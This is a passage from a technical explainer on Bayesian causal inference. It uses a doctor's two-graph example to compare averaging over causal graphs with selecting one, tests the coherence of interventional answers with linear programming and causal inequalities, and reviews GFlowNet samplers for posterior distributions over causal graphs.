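while 0.68² is 0.462. The same unknown graph governs both patients, so a success in one makes a success in the other more likely. The difference grows with the number of patients. Ten successes in a row have a probability of about 0.065, three times as high as 0.68¹⁰. Nor is 0.68 a success rate that the doctor should expect to see in the long run. That rate will be 0.8 or 0.5, depending on which graph is true.

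### Committing to the most probable graph

Researchers often choose one graph and proceed as if it were certain. Others refuse to weight the graphs at all and report a range. A compromise is to use a range of weights, an approach known as imprecise probability. In the doctor's case the methods give these answers:

| Method | Success in the first patient | Success in the second, after one success | Success in both |
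|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mixture | 0.68 | 0.712 | 0.484 |
| Most probable graph | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Range over both graphs | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Weight of graph A between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.52 |

Choosing graph A because it is more probable ignores a 40% chance that the intervention does nothing. It also makes the answer unstable. If the weight of graph A fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, while the mixture would hardly change.

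*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that the usual measure of uncertainty about an effect, its variance, has two parts, which are the average variance within each graph and the variance between the graphs' answers. In the doctor's case, the first part is zero because the parameters are known. The second is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.68)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.68)² = 0.0216, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15. Someone who commits to graph A would leave out the second part and report no uncertainty.

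Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa (2024), in *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks*, show the same effect in simulated data with five variables and 50 observations. They estimated the effects of interventions both with the true graph given and by averaging over graphs sampled from the posterior. When the true graph was not given, the estimates spread out considerably, but the true values stayed roughly within the 80% intervals.

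With many variables, even the most probable graph may hold only a small share of the total probability. *cyclinbayes* (2026), which describes a software package for Bayesian causal discovery, warns that a posterior over graphs often has several separate peaks and that the most probable graph represents only one of them. For users who need a single graph, the package picks the sampled graph with the smallest weighted distance to all the others. That graph may summarize the posterior better, but causal predictions made from it still depend on a single graph.

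Averaging can also be frequentist. *Estimation of Directed Acyclic Graphs by Frequentist Model Averaging* (2026) sets the weights without a prior, and in its simulations averaging beats selection. As data accumulate, the weights concentrate on the smallest correct graph. This concentration would not help the doctor, since graphs A and B have one arrow each and fit the records equally well.

### When averaging changes the decision

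A better probability is useful to a decision-maker only if it can change the decision. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, studies when this happens for two variables joined by an arrow of unknown direction. In one example, a government sees a correlation between job training and employment. Expanding the programme would help if training leads to employment, but not if people with good prospects are simply more likely to seek training.

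Kaptein finds that averaging is worthwhile when the causal direction is quite uncertain, the two graphs recommend very different actions, and the losses depend strongly on the action. In the doctor's case, for example, the intervention raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8 under graph A and has no effect under graph B. The average increase is 0.36. Suppose a success is worth 100 and the intervention costs 45. Someone who commits to graph A expects a gain of 60 − 45 = 15 and intervenes, while someone who averages expects a loss of 9 and does not. If the intervention cost 30, both would intervene, and if it cost 70, neither would.

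Kaptein also states a lower bound on the benefit of averaging, but it can't hold for every such decision. At a cost of 30, the two methods choose the same action, so the benefit is zero, yet every factor in the bound is positive.

Kaptein proves that averaging gives the lowest expected loss if the prior matches the process that generates the graphs and data. This is close to true by definition, since the method picks the action with the lowest average loss. His 6,400 simulation runs are more informative because they test whether averaging still helps when the weights are rough estimates. Each run drew the direction of the arrow at random and generated between 10 and 500 data points with non-linear effects or uneven noise. It then estimated the weights by resampling the data 100 times and counting how often a causal discovery method inferred each direction. The mean loss was 0.103 higher when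 selecting a single graph than when averaging. The gap was 0.144 with a discovery method based on additive noise and 0.0618 with one based on regression. It shrank as the samples grew, because the estimated weights moved towards 0 or 1.

These figures probably flatter averaging. The simulations score an action a by the loss

½(a − a*)² + λa²

where λ is the cost of intervening and a* is the best action. But a* already takes the cost into account, so the formula counts it twice and rewards actions that are too small. At λ = 0.9, the higher of the two costs tested, doing nothing scores better than a* itself. Averaging always leads to a smaller action than committing to X → Y, so some of its advantage may come from the scoring. The runs with λ = 0.1 suffer less from this problem, and there the gaps were 0.186 and 0.0828. They support averaging, though only in data that Kaptein designed so that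 the direction could be inferred. He ran no simulations with a binary X, for which he knew of no good method of estimating the weights.

The posterior mixture averages the graphs' predictions, and the decision comes afterwards. This order matters in a case that Kaptein presents as a failure of averaging, where two graphs imply effects of opposite sign and the loss is large unless the action has a big enough effect in either direction. Averaging the graphs' recommended actions would give a compromise near zero, which is the worst choice under both graphs. Averaging their expected losses, which is Kaptein's own definition of the method, would favour a large action and avoid the problem. Badly calibrated graph probabilities are a more serious problem for averaging, and Kaptein notes that selection can do better in that case.

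### Reporting a range

The doctor's weights depend on background knowledge, so one might prefer to do without them. In 2009, Marloes Maathuis and colleagues published IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"). According to Giudice and colleagues, it estimates a class of Markov equivalent graphs from the data and lists the effects those graphs allow. It assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* gives an example with three equivalent graphs, where the possible effects are 0 and bc, the product of two coefficients.

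The same approach would give the doctor two answers, 0.5 and 0.8. This list is an accurate report of what the records can show, and it doesn't depend on anyone's prior, but it omits information the doctor has. The list would be the same if graph A had a weight of 0.99, and a success under do(x=1) would not change it, since both graphs allow successes. Only enough experimental data to reject one of the graphs would shorten the list.

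A list also needs an extra rule before it can guide a decision. If the doctor prepares for the worst case, the decision always depends on graph B alone, and the doctor will refuse any intervention that has a downside, however small. A range is most useful when every value in it leads to the same decision, because then the weights don't matter.

Imprecise probabilities keep some of the background knowledge. If the doctor can say only that the weight of graph A lies between 0.5 and 0.7, applying the mixture formula to each weight in that interval gives answers from 0.65 to 0.71. Bayes' rule updates each weight after an experiment, and after one success the weights run from 0.62 to 0.79. If the doctor claims complete ignorance and allows every weight from 0 to 1, the answers run from 0.5 to 0.8. No success or failure can narrow that range, because a weight of 0 or 1 never changes as long as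 both graphs allow the result.

Imprecise probabilities therefore still use the posterior mixture, computed once for each prior in a set. The resulting range shows how much the answer depends on the prior, but it can leave the decision open. For example, if a success is worth 100 and the intervention costs 35, the doctor's expected gain lies between −5 and 7. A guardrail can settle such cases by always using the most cautious value in the range. If y=1 were a harm and the guardrail blocked actions that made it more than 70% likely, it would allow the action based on the single answer of 0.68 but block it based on the upper value of 0.71.

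## Which relations must hold between answers to different causal questions?

The posterior mixture uses one set of weights for every question, so a system that follows it cannot choose its answers separately. Suppose the doctor also asks how probable the first condition would be if someone brought about the second. Under graph A, X → Y, the second condition has no effect on the first, so the answer is 0.5. Under graph B, Y → X, it is 0.8. The mixture gives

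P(x=1 | do(y=1)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62

The answers to the doctor's two questions are therefore 0.68 and 0.62. Anyone who knows the graphs' predictions can calculate the weights implied by each answer and check whether the two sets of weights match.

### Searching for one posterior behind all the answers

Suppose a system has answered several questions, some about observations and some about interventions. Let qⱼ be its answer to question j, and P_G(j) the answer that candidate G gives. The system's answers have interventional coherence if there are weights w_G that satisfy

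w_G ≥ 0 for every G

Σ_G w_G = 1

Σ_G w_G · P_G(j) = qⱼ for every question j

This is a feasibility problem, where the task is to determine whether any solution exists. All the conditions are linear in the weights, so standard linear programming software can solve it if the list of candidates is short enough.

The doctor's case can be checked by hand. The answer to the first question is 0.8 w_A + 0.5 w_B, which equals 0.5 + 0.3 w_A because the weights must add up to 1. Similarly, the answer to the second is 0.5 + 0.3 w_B. An answer of 0.68 to the first question implies that w_A = 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6, and an answer of 0.62 to the second implies that w_B = 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4. These weights add up to 1, so a posterior exists.

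Suppose a second system answers 0.75 and 0.72. Each answer would be acceptable alone, because it lies between 0.5 and 0.8. But the first implies a weight of 0.83 on graph A, and the second implies a weight of 0.73 on graph B. These weights add up to 1.57, not 1, so no posterior over the two graphs gives both answers. For these graphs, coherent answers to the two questions always add up to 1.3.

The condition is less strict if a hidden common cause might explain the correlation. Let C be a graph in which a hidden variable causes both conditions and no arrow joins X and Y. Under C, neither intervention has any effect, so both answers are 0.5. The weights on A, B and C must add up to 1, so the weights on A and B need only add up to at most 1. For example, answers of 0.65 and 0.56 imply weights of 0.5 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.3 on C. The second system's answers fail even this less strict condition.

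The test can also include questions that depend on earlier results. If the system gives an answer q for the probability of y after some evidence e, the condition on the weights is

Σ_G w_G · [P_G(y, e) − q · P_G(e)] = 0

which is linear too. Take a system that gives 0.68 for the first patient under do(x=1) and, after a success, 0.68 again for the second. The first answer implies a weight of 0.6 on graph A, but the second implies a starting weight of 0.48. The system is incoherent because it has failed to learn from the success, which should have raised its answer to 0.712.

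Answers can pass the test even if the weights behind them are wrong. For example, answers of 0.53 and 0.77 are coherent because weights of 0.1 on graph A and 0.9 on graph B produce them, but the doctor's background knowledge favours graph A.

### What incoherent answers would cost a bettor

In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as prices for bets. He showed that a person whose prices break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A similar argument applies to answers to causal questions.

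Suppose one ticket pays $1 if y=1 in a patient whose X has been set to 1, and another pays $1 if x=1 in a different patient whose Y has been set to 1. A person who trusts the second system should be willing to pay $0.75 for the first ticket and $0.72 for the other, or $1.47 for both. Together the tickets return an average of $1.30 under graph A ($0.80 + $0.50) or graph B ($0.50 + $0.80), and $1.00 under graph C. The buyer therefore loses an average of $0.17 under A or B and $0.47 under C.

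Linear programming theory guarantees that a bet like this exists whenever the weights do not. Either some posterior reproduces all the answers, or there are stakes sⱼ such that

Σⱼ sⱼ qⱼ > Σⱼ sⱼ P_G(j) for every candidate G

The left side is the price of the bets at the system's own probabilities, and the right side is their expected return under G. A negative stake means selling a ticket. If a posterior exists, the price of any set of bets is a weighted average of the expected returns, so it cannot be higher than all of them.

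Unlike de Finetti's bettor, the buyer does not lose every time. The tickets depend on different patients, and under either graph both pay out with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves the buyer $0.53 ahead. The two prices are consistent with the rules of probability, since two separate events can have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.72. They conflict only with what the candidate graphs imply, so the buyer loses in expectation under every candidate but is not certain to lose on a single trial.

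Over 100 rounds at the same prices, the expected loss is $17 and the chance of ending with a profit is below 1%, although a system that learned from the results would change its prices along the way. The loss would be certain from the start if each ticket paid the success rate of a very large trial instead of a single outcome. One rate would be 0.8 and the other 0.5, so the buyer would receive $1.30 for $1.47 whichever ticket had the higher rate.

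Physicists use the same reasoning to test whether events have a definite causal order. *The simplest causal inequalities and their violation* (Branciard, Araújo and colleagues, 2015) analyses a game in which Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and try to guess the other's. If Alice acts first, she can send her bit to Bob but cannot know his, so she guesses correctly half the time, and both guess correctly at most half the time. The same limit applies if Bob acts first, or if chance decides who does, because averaging the two cases cannot raise the success rate above one half. A higher success rate would therefore rule out every mixture of the two orders.

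### Relations that survive averaging

The last step of that argument works for any linear relation. If every candidate satisfies the same linear equation or inequality, so does every weighted average of them, so an evaluator can check such relations without knowing the weights.

The simplest is P(x | do(x)) = 1, which says that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. Galles and Pearl (1998) call this effectiveness in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*. Their second basic property, composition, concerns a variable that already has the value someone is about to give it. Forcing it to take that value changes nothing else. In the doctor's records, 40% of patients have both conditions. Setting X to 1 leaves these patients as they are, so at least 40% of all patients would have the second condition under do(x=1). Another 10% have the first condition without the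 second, and setting X to 1 does nothing to them either. In general,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, not y)

which here means that the answer must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. The doctor's 0.68 does, and so does the second system's 0.75. These limits hold whatever the hidden causes may be.

If X comes before Y in every candidate graph, intervening on Y cannot change the probability of X, and averaging the graphs' predictions preserves this. The relation does not apply to the doctor's two conditions, because the candidate graphs disagree about their order. It would apply to the patient's age if both graphs included it, since setting either condition should not change the probability of any age.

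Tian, Kang and Pearl (2006), in *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, added a family of inequalities that connect different interventions. For two variables, the most useful is

1 − P(x | do(y)) − P(y | do(x)) + P(x, y) ≥ 0

In any acyclic model, the left side is the probability that both X would not equal x under do(y) and Y would not equal y under do(x), so it cannot be negative. With the doctor's numbers, the two answers can therefore add up to at most 1.4. The second system's answers add up to 1.47, so they are incoherent under any acyclic graph with any number of hidden causes. If such numbers came from real experiments, Tian and colleagues would conclude that there might be feedback loops or that the interventions were faulty, perhaps because of side effects.

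### Relations that hold in each graph but not in the average

Other relations are true in every candidate and false in the mixture. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A New Characterization of the Experimental Implications of Causal Bayesian Networks*, identified three "norms of coherence" that characterise the predictions of a single causal graph without hidden common causes. One is effectiveness. Another, the Markov property, is a product rule, which for two variables reads

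P(x, y) = P(x | do(y)) · P(y | do(x))

Graphs A and B both satisfy the relation, since 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.5 both equal 0.4. The mixture does not, because 0.62 × 0.68 = 0.4216, while the average of the two graphs' products is still 0.4. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, and here the gap of 0.0216 equals the variance between the graphs' answers.

The third norm, recursiveness, rules out causal loops. For two variables, it requires that either X does not affect Y or Y does not affect X. In graph A, setting Y leaves the probability of x=1 at 0.5, and in graph B, setting X leaves the probability of y=1 at 0.5. In the mixture, these probabilities are 0.68 and 0.62, so both interventions appear to have an effect. No single acyclic model gives both numbers, even with hidden causes, because one of them would have to be 0.5. Mixing can violate an either-or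 condition like this one because two points can each satisfy a different half of it while the point midway between them satisfies neither. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* traces some problems in Galles and Pearl's original completeness proof to a formal language that lacked "or".

Equations that rely on a particular graph usually fail too. Judea Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for working out when a do-query has the same answer as an observational question. Under graph A, for example, P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), but the doctor's answers are 0.68 and 0.8. Even an equation that holds in every candidate may fail after averaging if it contains a conditional probability. The two equally likely models in the previous section both had an arrow from X to Y and no hidden cause, so seeing x=1 and doing x=1 gave the same answer within each model, but the mixture gave 0.74 for seeing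 and 0.5 for doing.

Averaging over graphs can also remove conditional independences. *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (2020) studies populations whose members follow different graphs, which involves the same kind of averaging. Its method finds the independences that remain by using a graph with a separate copy of every variable for each component of the mixture, plus one extra node.

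The table applies several of these relations to the doctor's example.

| Relation | Graph A | Graph B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(x=1 \| do(x=1)) = 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| P(y=1 \| do(x=1)) is between 0.4 and 0.9 | holds (0.8) | holds (0.5) | holds (0.68) |
| The two answers add up to at most 1.4 | holds (1.3) | holds (1.3) | holds (1.3) |
| The product of the two answers is 0.4 | holds | holds | fails (0.4216) |
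| At most one intervention has an effect | holds | holds | fails |
| P(y=1 \| do(x=1)) = P(y=1 \| x=1) | holds | fails | fails |

An evaluator who applied the last three rows as tests would wrongly flag the doctor's honest answers. A system that committed to graph A would answer 0.8 and 0.5 and pass all six tests. Training a system to pass tests designed for a single graph would therefore reward overconfidence.

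### Comparing models of different variables

So far, every question has been about the same two variables. A system may instead build a small model for each question, as the Scientist AI's Explainer would, and these models may share only some of their variables. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2022) examines when separate causal models can be parts of one larger model whose graph is known.

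Suppose one study finds that X raises the probability of y=1 from 0.2 to 0.8. Another study, which did not record X, finds that a second cause, W, does the same. X and W are independent, and each is present in half of all patients. The two findings cannot both be right, although each is plausible alone. If each cause had an average effect of 0.6, having both causes rather than neither would raise the probability by 1.2, which is impossible because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

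If W only raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the studies are compatible, and together they determine the share of patients in whom X prevents the second condition. Based on the first study alone, this share could be anything from 0 to 20%, as long as the share in whom X causes the condition is 60 percentage points larger. No experiment on X and Y alone can determine the share, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without X. When the studies are combined, the share must be zero, because otherwise no joint model exists. Gresele and colleagues obtain such results by searching for a distribution over the 16 ways in which Y could respond to two binary causes, subject to linear constraints. They describe this as a new way to falsify a causal model, by adding variables instead of data.

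Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, turn the idea into a test for causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data. They run an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and compare the results. In their opening example, a standard algorithm run on X, Y and a third variable gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). When the third variable is replaced with a different one, it gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y). With the doctor's numbers, the first run would give 0.8 and the second 0.5. The two results cannot both be correct, so either the data violate the algorithm's assumptions or the sample is too small.

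Faller and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated datasets that met the assumptions of the algorithm they were testing, and still found many contradictions. The share of contradictory claims about effects correlated with the number of wrong arrows in the inferred graph (0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was). When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked one at least as good as the other in 72% of the datasets. The score is therefore informative about accuracy but far from decisive.

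Passing is necessary for an algorithm to be right, but not sufficient. An algorithm can pass if it makes no testable predictions, for instance by including a hidden common cause between every pair of variables, so that no effect can be determined from the data.

The test also assumes that one causal model generated all the data and that each run selects a single graph. It needs two changes to apply to a system that averages over graphs. First, the system's answers have to be compared with a posterior over models, because no single model gives 0.68 and 0.62. Second, the system has to use the same data in every run. A third variable can be evidence about the direction of an arrow, so a Bayesian who sees different variables in each run may reasonably arrive at different weights. If the data stay fixed, the answer to a do-query should not depend on which other variables the question mentions.

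### How the cost grows

For two variables, the feasibility test takes a few lines of arithmetic. With five, the linear program has 29,281 unknown weights, one for each graph, and is still manageable. With ten, there are too many graphs to list. If the mechanisms are also uncertain, each graph stands for infinitely many causal models.

The number of possible questions also grows with the number of variables. An experimenter can leave each binary variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so n variables allow 3ⁿ different experiments, counting doing nothing as one. That is 9 for two variables and 59,049 for ten. The number of ways a binary variable can respond to its causes grows even faster, from 4 with one binary cause to 16 with two, 256 with three and 65,536 with four.

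By Carathéodory's theorem, if any posterior reproduces m answers, then so does one that gives positive weight to at most m + 1 candidates. Such a posterior is a short proof that the answers are coherent, although finding one can be harder than checking it. The theorem also limits what a few answers can reveal. Two answers, for example, can never show that a system is spreading its probability over more than three graphs.

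A related problem is deciding whether a single causal model can satisfy a given list of probability statements. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is NP-complete for linear statements about interventions with every term written out, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. If the statements may abbreviate long sums over many variables, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, a class that most researchers believe to be harder. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) proves that for linear statements, the running time stays manageable as the list grows, provided that the number of variables and the number of values per variable are both small. It also proves that both conditions are necessary under standard assumptions. These results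 are about one model, so they do not directly show how much computation it takes to find a mixture.

Physicists face the same mixture problem. The correlations that Branciard and colleagues studied form a geometric solid. Each corner represents a deterministic strategy, and each flat face represents a linear inequality that all mixtures satisfy. With two parties, the solid has 112 corners and 48 faces, 16 of which represent only the condition that probabilities are not negative. *Multipartite Causal Correlations* (2016) reports 680 corners and 13,074 faces for three parties, even in a simplified version where each party produces an output for only one of its two inputs.

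*Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026) points out that researchers can look for a limited number of faces, and that a single violation rules out every mixture. An evaluator of causal answers can likewise check only some of the faces. Tian and colleagues' inequalities require no list of graphs, and n binary variables give 4ⁿ inequalities, or about a million for ten variables. A practical check could start with these and the simple bounds, and keep the full search for small groups of variables. It would miss some incoherent answers but would not flag coherent ones, as long as the system's answers are exact and its candidate graphs have no causal loops.

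### How much depends on the candidates

Whether answers are coherent depends on which models the evaluator allows. For each of four pairs of answers to the doctor's two questions, the table shows whether a posterior exists under three sets of candidate models.

| Answers | Sum | Graphs A and B | Graphs A, B and C | Any acyclic graph, any hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 and 0.62 | 1.30 | yes | yes | yes |
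| 0.65 and 0.56 | 1.21 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.70 and 0.65 | 1.35 | no | no | yes |
| 0.75 and 0.72 | 1.47 | no | no | no |

The third pair is possible if X affects Y and a hidden variable also affects both. The observed frequencies then allow P(y=1 | do(x=1)) to be as high as 0.9. An equal mixture of that model and graph B gives 0.70 and 0.65. An evaluator who had ruled out such a model would call these answers incoherent, even though the evaluator and the system actually disagree about hidden causes. Testing against a broader set of candidate models avoids such false alarms but misses some errors. For example, if the system itself had ruled out hidden causes, the third pair would be a mistake that the broadest test cannot detect.

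The candidate graphs may also omit less obvious cases, such as those where one variable determines which of two others comes first. *Correlations and quantum circuits with dynamical causal order* (2025) compares such cases with mixtures of fixed orders, for three parties. The mixtures obey eight additional inequalities, which a changing order can violate. An evaluator who listed only fixed graphs would flag a system that had correctly allowed for the order to change.

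An incomplete list of candidates can do more harm when the check passes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repeatedly intervenes on a real system and discards every candidate that predicts the wrong result. Once the remaining candidates agree about all interventions up to a chosen cost, the method certifies their predictions. In tests on image classifiers, the candidates were simplified causal accounts of how a network reaches its output. Every certificate was correct when the true account was on the list. But some networks bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on, and certificates about that unit could then be wrong without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these faulty certificates.

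## How does a GFlowNet sample causal graphs, and how accurate is it?

The doctor can work out a posterior over two graphs by hand, but with more variables, the denominator of Bayes' rule soon has too many terms to sum. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis et al., 2022) puts the practical limit for listing all graphs at five variables.

Some exact methods can handle more variables by reusing partial sums, provided that a graph's score splits into one factor per variable. According to Deleu, drawing exact samples this way can take as few as 2.829ᵈ steps for d variables. That is about a billion steps for 20 variables, but 4 × 10²² for 50.

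Beyond that, researchers have to approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from graph to graph by proposing small changes, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit each graph in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule uses only ratios of probabilities, so the denominator cancels. But MCMC can take very long to get from one group of probable graphs to another if the graphs in between are improbable. Variational methods instead take a family of distributions that are easy to sample and adjust one to resemble the posterior. They have trouble ruling out cycles. One of them, DiBS, only discourages cycles, and 1.5% of the graphs it sampled in a test on protein data contained one.

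### Building a graph one edge at a time

A GFlowNet also avoids computing the denominator, but it builds every graph from scratch, so no sample depends on the one before. The first GFlowNet for this purpose was DAG-GFlowNet, from the 2022 paper. Each run starts with the empty graph, which has all the variables and no arrows. At each step, a neural network takes the current graph and outputs the probability of stopping there and, if the run continues, the probability of each arrow that could be added next.

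A mask sets this probability to zero for arrows that are already present and for arrows that would close a cycle. Adding X → Y closes a cycle if a directed path already leads from Y to X. To check this, the program keeps a table of which variables have directed paths to which others, and updates it after every step. This takes much less computation than searching the whole graph for cycles each time.

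The reward for stopping at graph G is the numerator of Bayes' rule:

R(G) = P(D | G) P(G)

Sampling graphs in proportion to this reward is complicated because a run can add the arrows in any order, so there are k! routes to a graph with k arrows. With three variables, 48 possible steps connect the 25 graphs, and each graph with three arrows has six routes. If the network only made steps towards high rewards more likely, graphs with many routes would be sampled too often.

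To correct for this, the method uses a backward probability, P_B(G | G′), which says how likely it is that a run at G′ came from G. DAG-GFlowNet fixes it in advance. If G′ has k arrows, each of the k graphs with one arrow fewer gets a backward probability of 1/k. Training then tries to satisfy the detailed-balance condition for every step from a graph G to a graph G′ with one more arrow:

R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P(stop | G) = R(G) P(G′ | G) P(stop | G′)

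To see why this yields the posterior, define the flow through a graph as F(G) = R(G) / P(stop | G). The condition becomes

F(G) P(G′ | G) = F(G′) P_B(G | G′)

The left side is the flow that moves from G to G′. Adding up both sides over all the graphs that lead to G′ gives a total inflow of F(G′), because the backward probabilities sum to 1. Every run starts at the empty graph G₀, so the probability that a run passes through G′ is F(G′) / F(G₀). The probability that it stops there is

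P(stop | G′) F(G′) / F(G₀) = R(G′) / F(G₀)

Every graph's reward is thus divided by the same number, F(G₀). Since the stopping probabilities add up to 1, F(G₀) must equal the sum of all the rewards, which is the denominator that the GFlowNet does not need to compute.

In practice, the two sides never match exactly. Training minimises the squared logarithm of their ratio, averaged over a selection of steps. This requires only the ratio R(G′) / R(G), which usually depends only on the variable that gains a parent. Most of the steps come from the network's own runs, and some are random, for exploration. Because the reward depends on the data, the network must be retrained for each new dataset.

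A later variant, trajectory balance, applies one condition to a whole run instead of a single step:

Z · P(run) = R(G) · P_B(run | G)

P(run) is the probability of all the choices in the run, including the decision to stop, and P_B(run | G) is the product of the backward probabilities. The network also learns Z, an estimate of the total reward.

### The doctor's two graphs

Suppose the doctor has only a few patient records, so it is still possible that the two conditions are unrelated. Let the rewards be 1 for the empty graph, 5.4 for graph A (X → Y) and 3.6 for graph B (Y → X), in some common unit. From A or B, the only other arrow would close a cycle, so the run must stop there. The backward probabilities are also 1, because A and B can each come only from the empty graph. For the two possible steps, the detailed-balance condition says

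5.4 × P(stop | empty) = P(A | empty)

3.6 × P(stop | empty) = P(B | empty)

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the network should stop immediately with probability 0.1, add X → Y with probability 0.54 and add Y → X with probability 0.36. These are the rewards divided by their total of 10, although neither equation contains that total. If an untrained network gave each option probability 1/3, the two sides of the first equation would differ by a factor of 5.4 and those of the second by a factor of 3.6. Training would lower the probability of stopping and raise the probability of X → Y more than that of Y → X.

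As records accumulate, the empty graph becomes negligible, and the sampler should draw A in 60% of runs and B in 40%.

### Sampling the mechanisms too

A graph alone cannot answer a do-query, because the answer also depends on the mechanisms. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, extended the method to sample both. Their version, JSP-GFN, first builds a graph in the same way. When it stops, it draws the parameters θ from a distribution that the network computes for that graph. The reward is now

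R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) P(G)

and the balance condition is almost the same as before, with the probability density of the chosen parameters in place of the probability of stopping.

DAG-GFlowNet needs the marginal likelihood P(D | G), which has a convenient formula only for a few kinds of mechanism, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise. JSP-GFN needs only the likelihood for the particular parameters it has drawn, so the mechanisms can be neural networks. It can also train on small batches of data. One weakness is that it draws the parameters from a normal distribution, which has a single peak, whereas the true posterior over neural network parameters generally has many.

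### Accuracy on up to five variables

Five variables allow only 29,281 causal graphs, so researchers can score every graph and compare a sampler with the exact posterior. In 2022, Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 random linear-Gaussian networks, drawing 100 observations from each. They compared the GFlowNet's estimates with the exact probabilities of three features: an arrow from one variable to another, a directed path from one variable to another, and one variable's membership in another's Markov blanket (the other variable's parents, children and children's other parents). For all three features, the estimates correlated strongly with the exact values.

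The 2023 paper repeated the test for JSP-GFN. The root-mean-square error in the arrow probabilities was 0.018, and their correlation with the exact values was 0.998. The best competitor, a variational method called BCD Nets, had an error of 0.215. Two MCMC methods had errors of 0.357 and almost no correlation with the exact values. They had to sample parameters as well as graphs, and the number of parameters changes with the graph, which makes an MCMC walk much harder. Their errors are therefore weak evidence about MCMC methods that sample only graphs.

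Correct arrow probabilities do not guarantee that the sampler combines arrows correctly. In *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) therefore compared whole distributions over graphs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. They trained the sampler either only on its own runs or on more exploratory ones. The table gives the average divergence from the exact posterior.

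| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance, with exploration | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, with exploration | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own runs only | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Variational, own runs only | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Variational, with exploration | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

Standard inequalities convert these figures into bounds on total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under two distributions. For five variables, the average distance is at most about 0.03 for the GFlowNets that explored and at least 0.28 for the one that did not. On average, the GFlowNets that explored would therefore estimate the probability of any event, such as "X affects Y", to within about three percentage points of the exact value.

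Exploration thus matters more than the choice between a GFlowNet and a variational method. Without exploration, the two behave almost identically, and Whitammer and colleagues proved that they give the same average training signal when a sampler trains on its own runs. With exploration, a variational method has to reweight the exploratory runs to correct for how they were generated, and the weights can vary so much that they obscure the training signal. A GFlowNet needs no reweighting, because its balance conditions should hold on every run, exploratory or not.

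These are early results, on simulated data with 100 observations and at most five variables, where exact computation was possible anyway.

### Larger graphs and larger datasets

One comparison with an exact posterior goes beyond five variables, using measurements of 11 proteins in 5,400 human immune cells, some from experiments that perturbed particular proteins. An earlier study had computed exact arrow probabilities for these data without listing the graphs. Deleu and colleagues scored each method by how well its probabilities separate arrows in a published reference graph from arrows not in it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, DAG-GFlowNet 0.700 and MCMC 0.665. The reference graph may be wrong in places, but the gap of 0.116 between the exact posterior and DAG-GFlowNet suggests that the sampler lost a good part of the information in the exact posterior.

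A second test used data from 853 cells, without the experiments. The GFlowNet drew many different graphs, including several from the same Markov equivalence class. BCD Nets returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples. A method like that might give the doctor graph A every time and never graph B. On simulated data with 50 variables, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with the other methods, but its results varied more, in part because the network had not fitted the balance conditions well.

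More data can also make training harder. In the doctor's case, each new record raises the logarithm of R(A) / R(empty) by about 0.19 on average. After 1,000 records, the network must learn that stopping at once is about e¹⁹³ times less probable than adding X → Y. It must also keep the probabilities of the two arrows at 0.6 and 0.4. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by only 0.4, so an error that is tiny relative to 193 can erase the difference.

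JSP-GFN had this problem with 4,200 protein measurements. If a sampler is accurate, a plot of the log-probability of drawing each causal model against the model's log-reward should have a slope of 1. With all the data, the slope was clearly different from 1, and the network underestimated the probability of the models it drew. With 100 randomly chosen measurements, the slope was much closer to 1. Rescaling the rewards would make training easier but change the target distribution, so the 2022 paper suggests starting with a flattened version of the posterior and gradually sharpening it.

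### Lost modes

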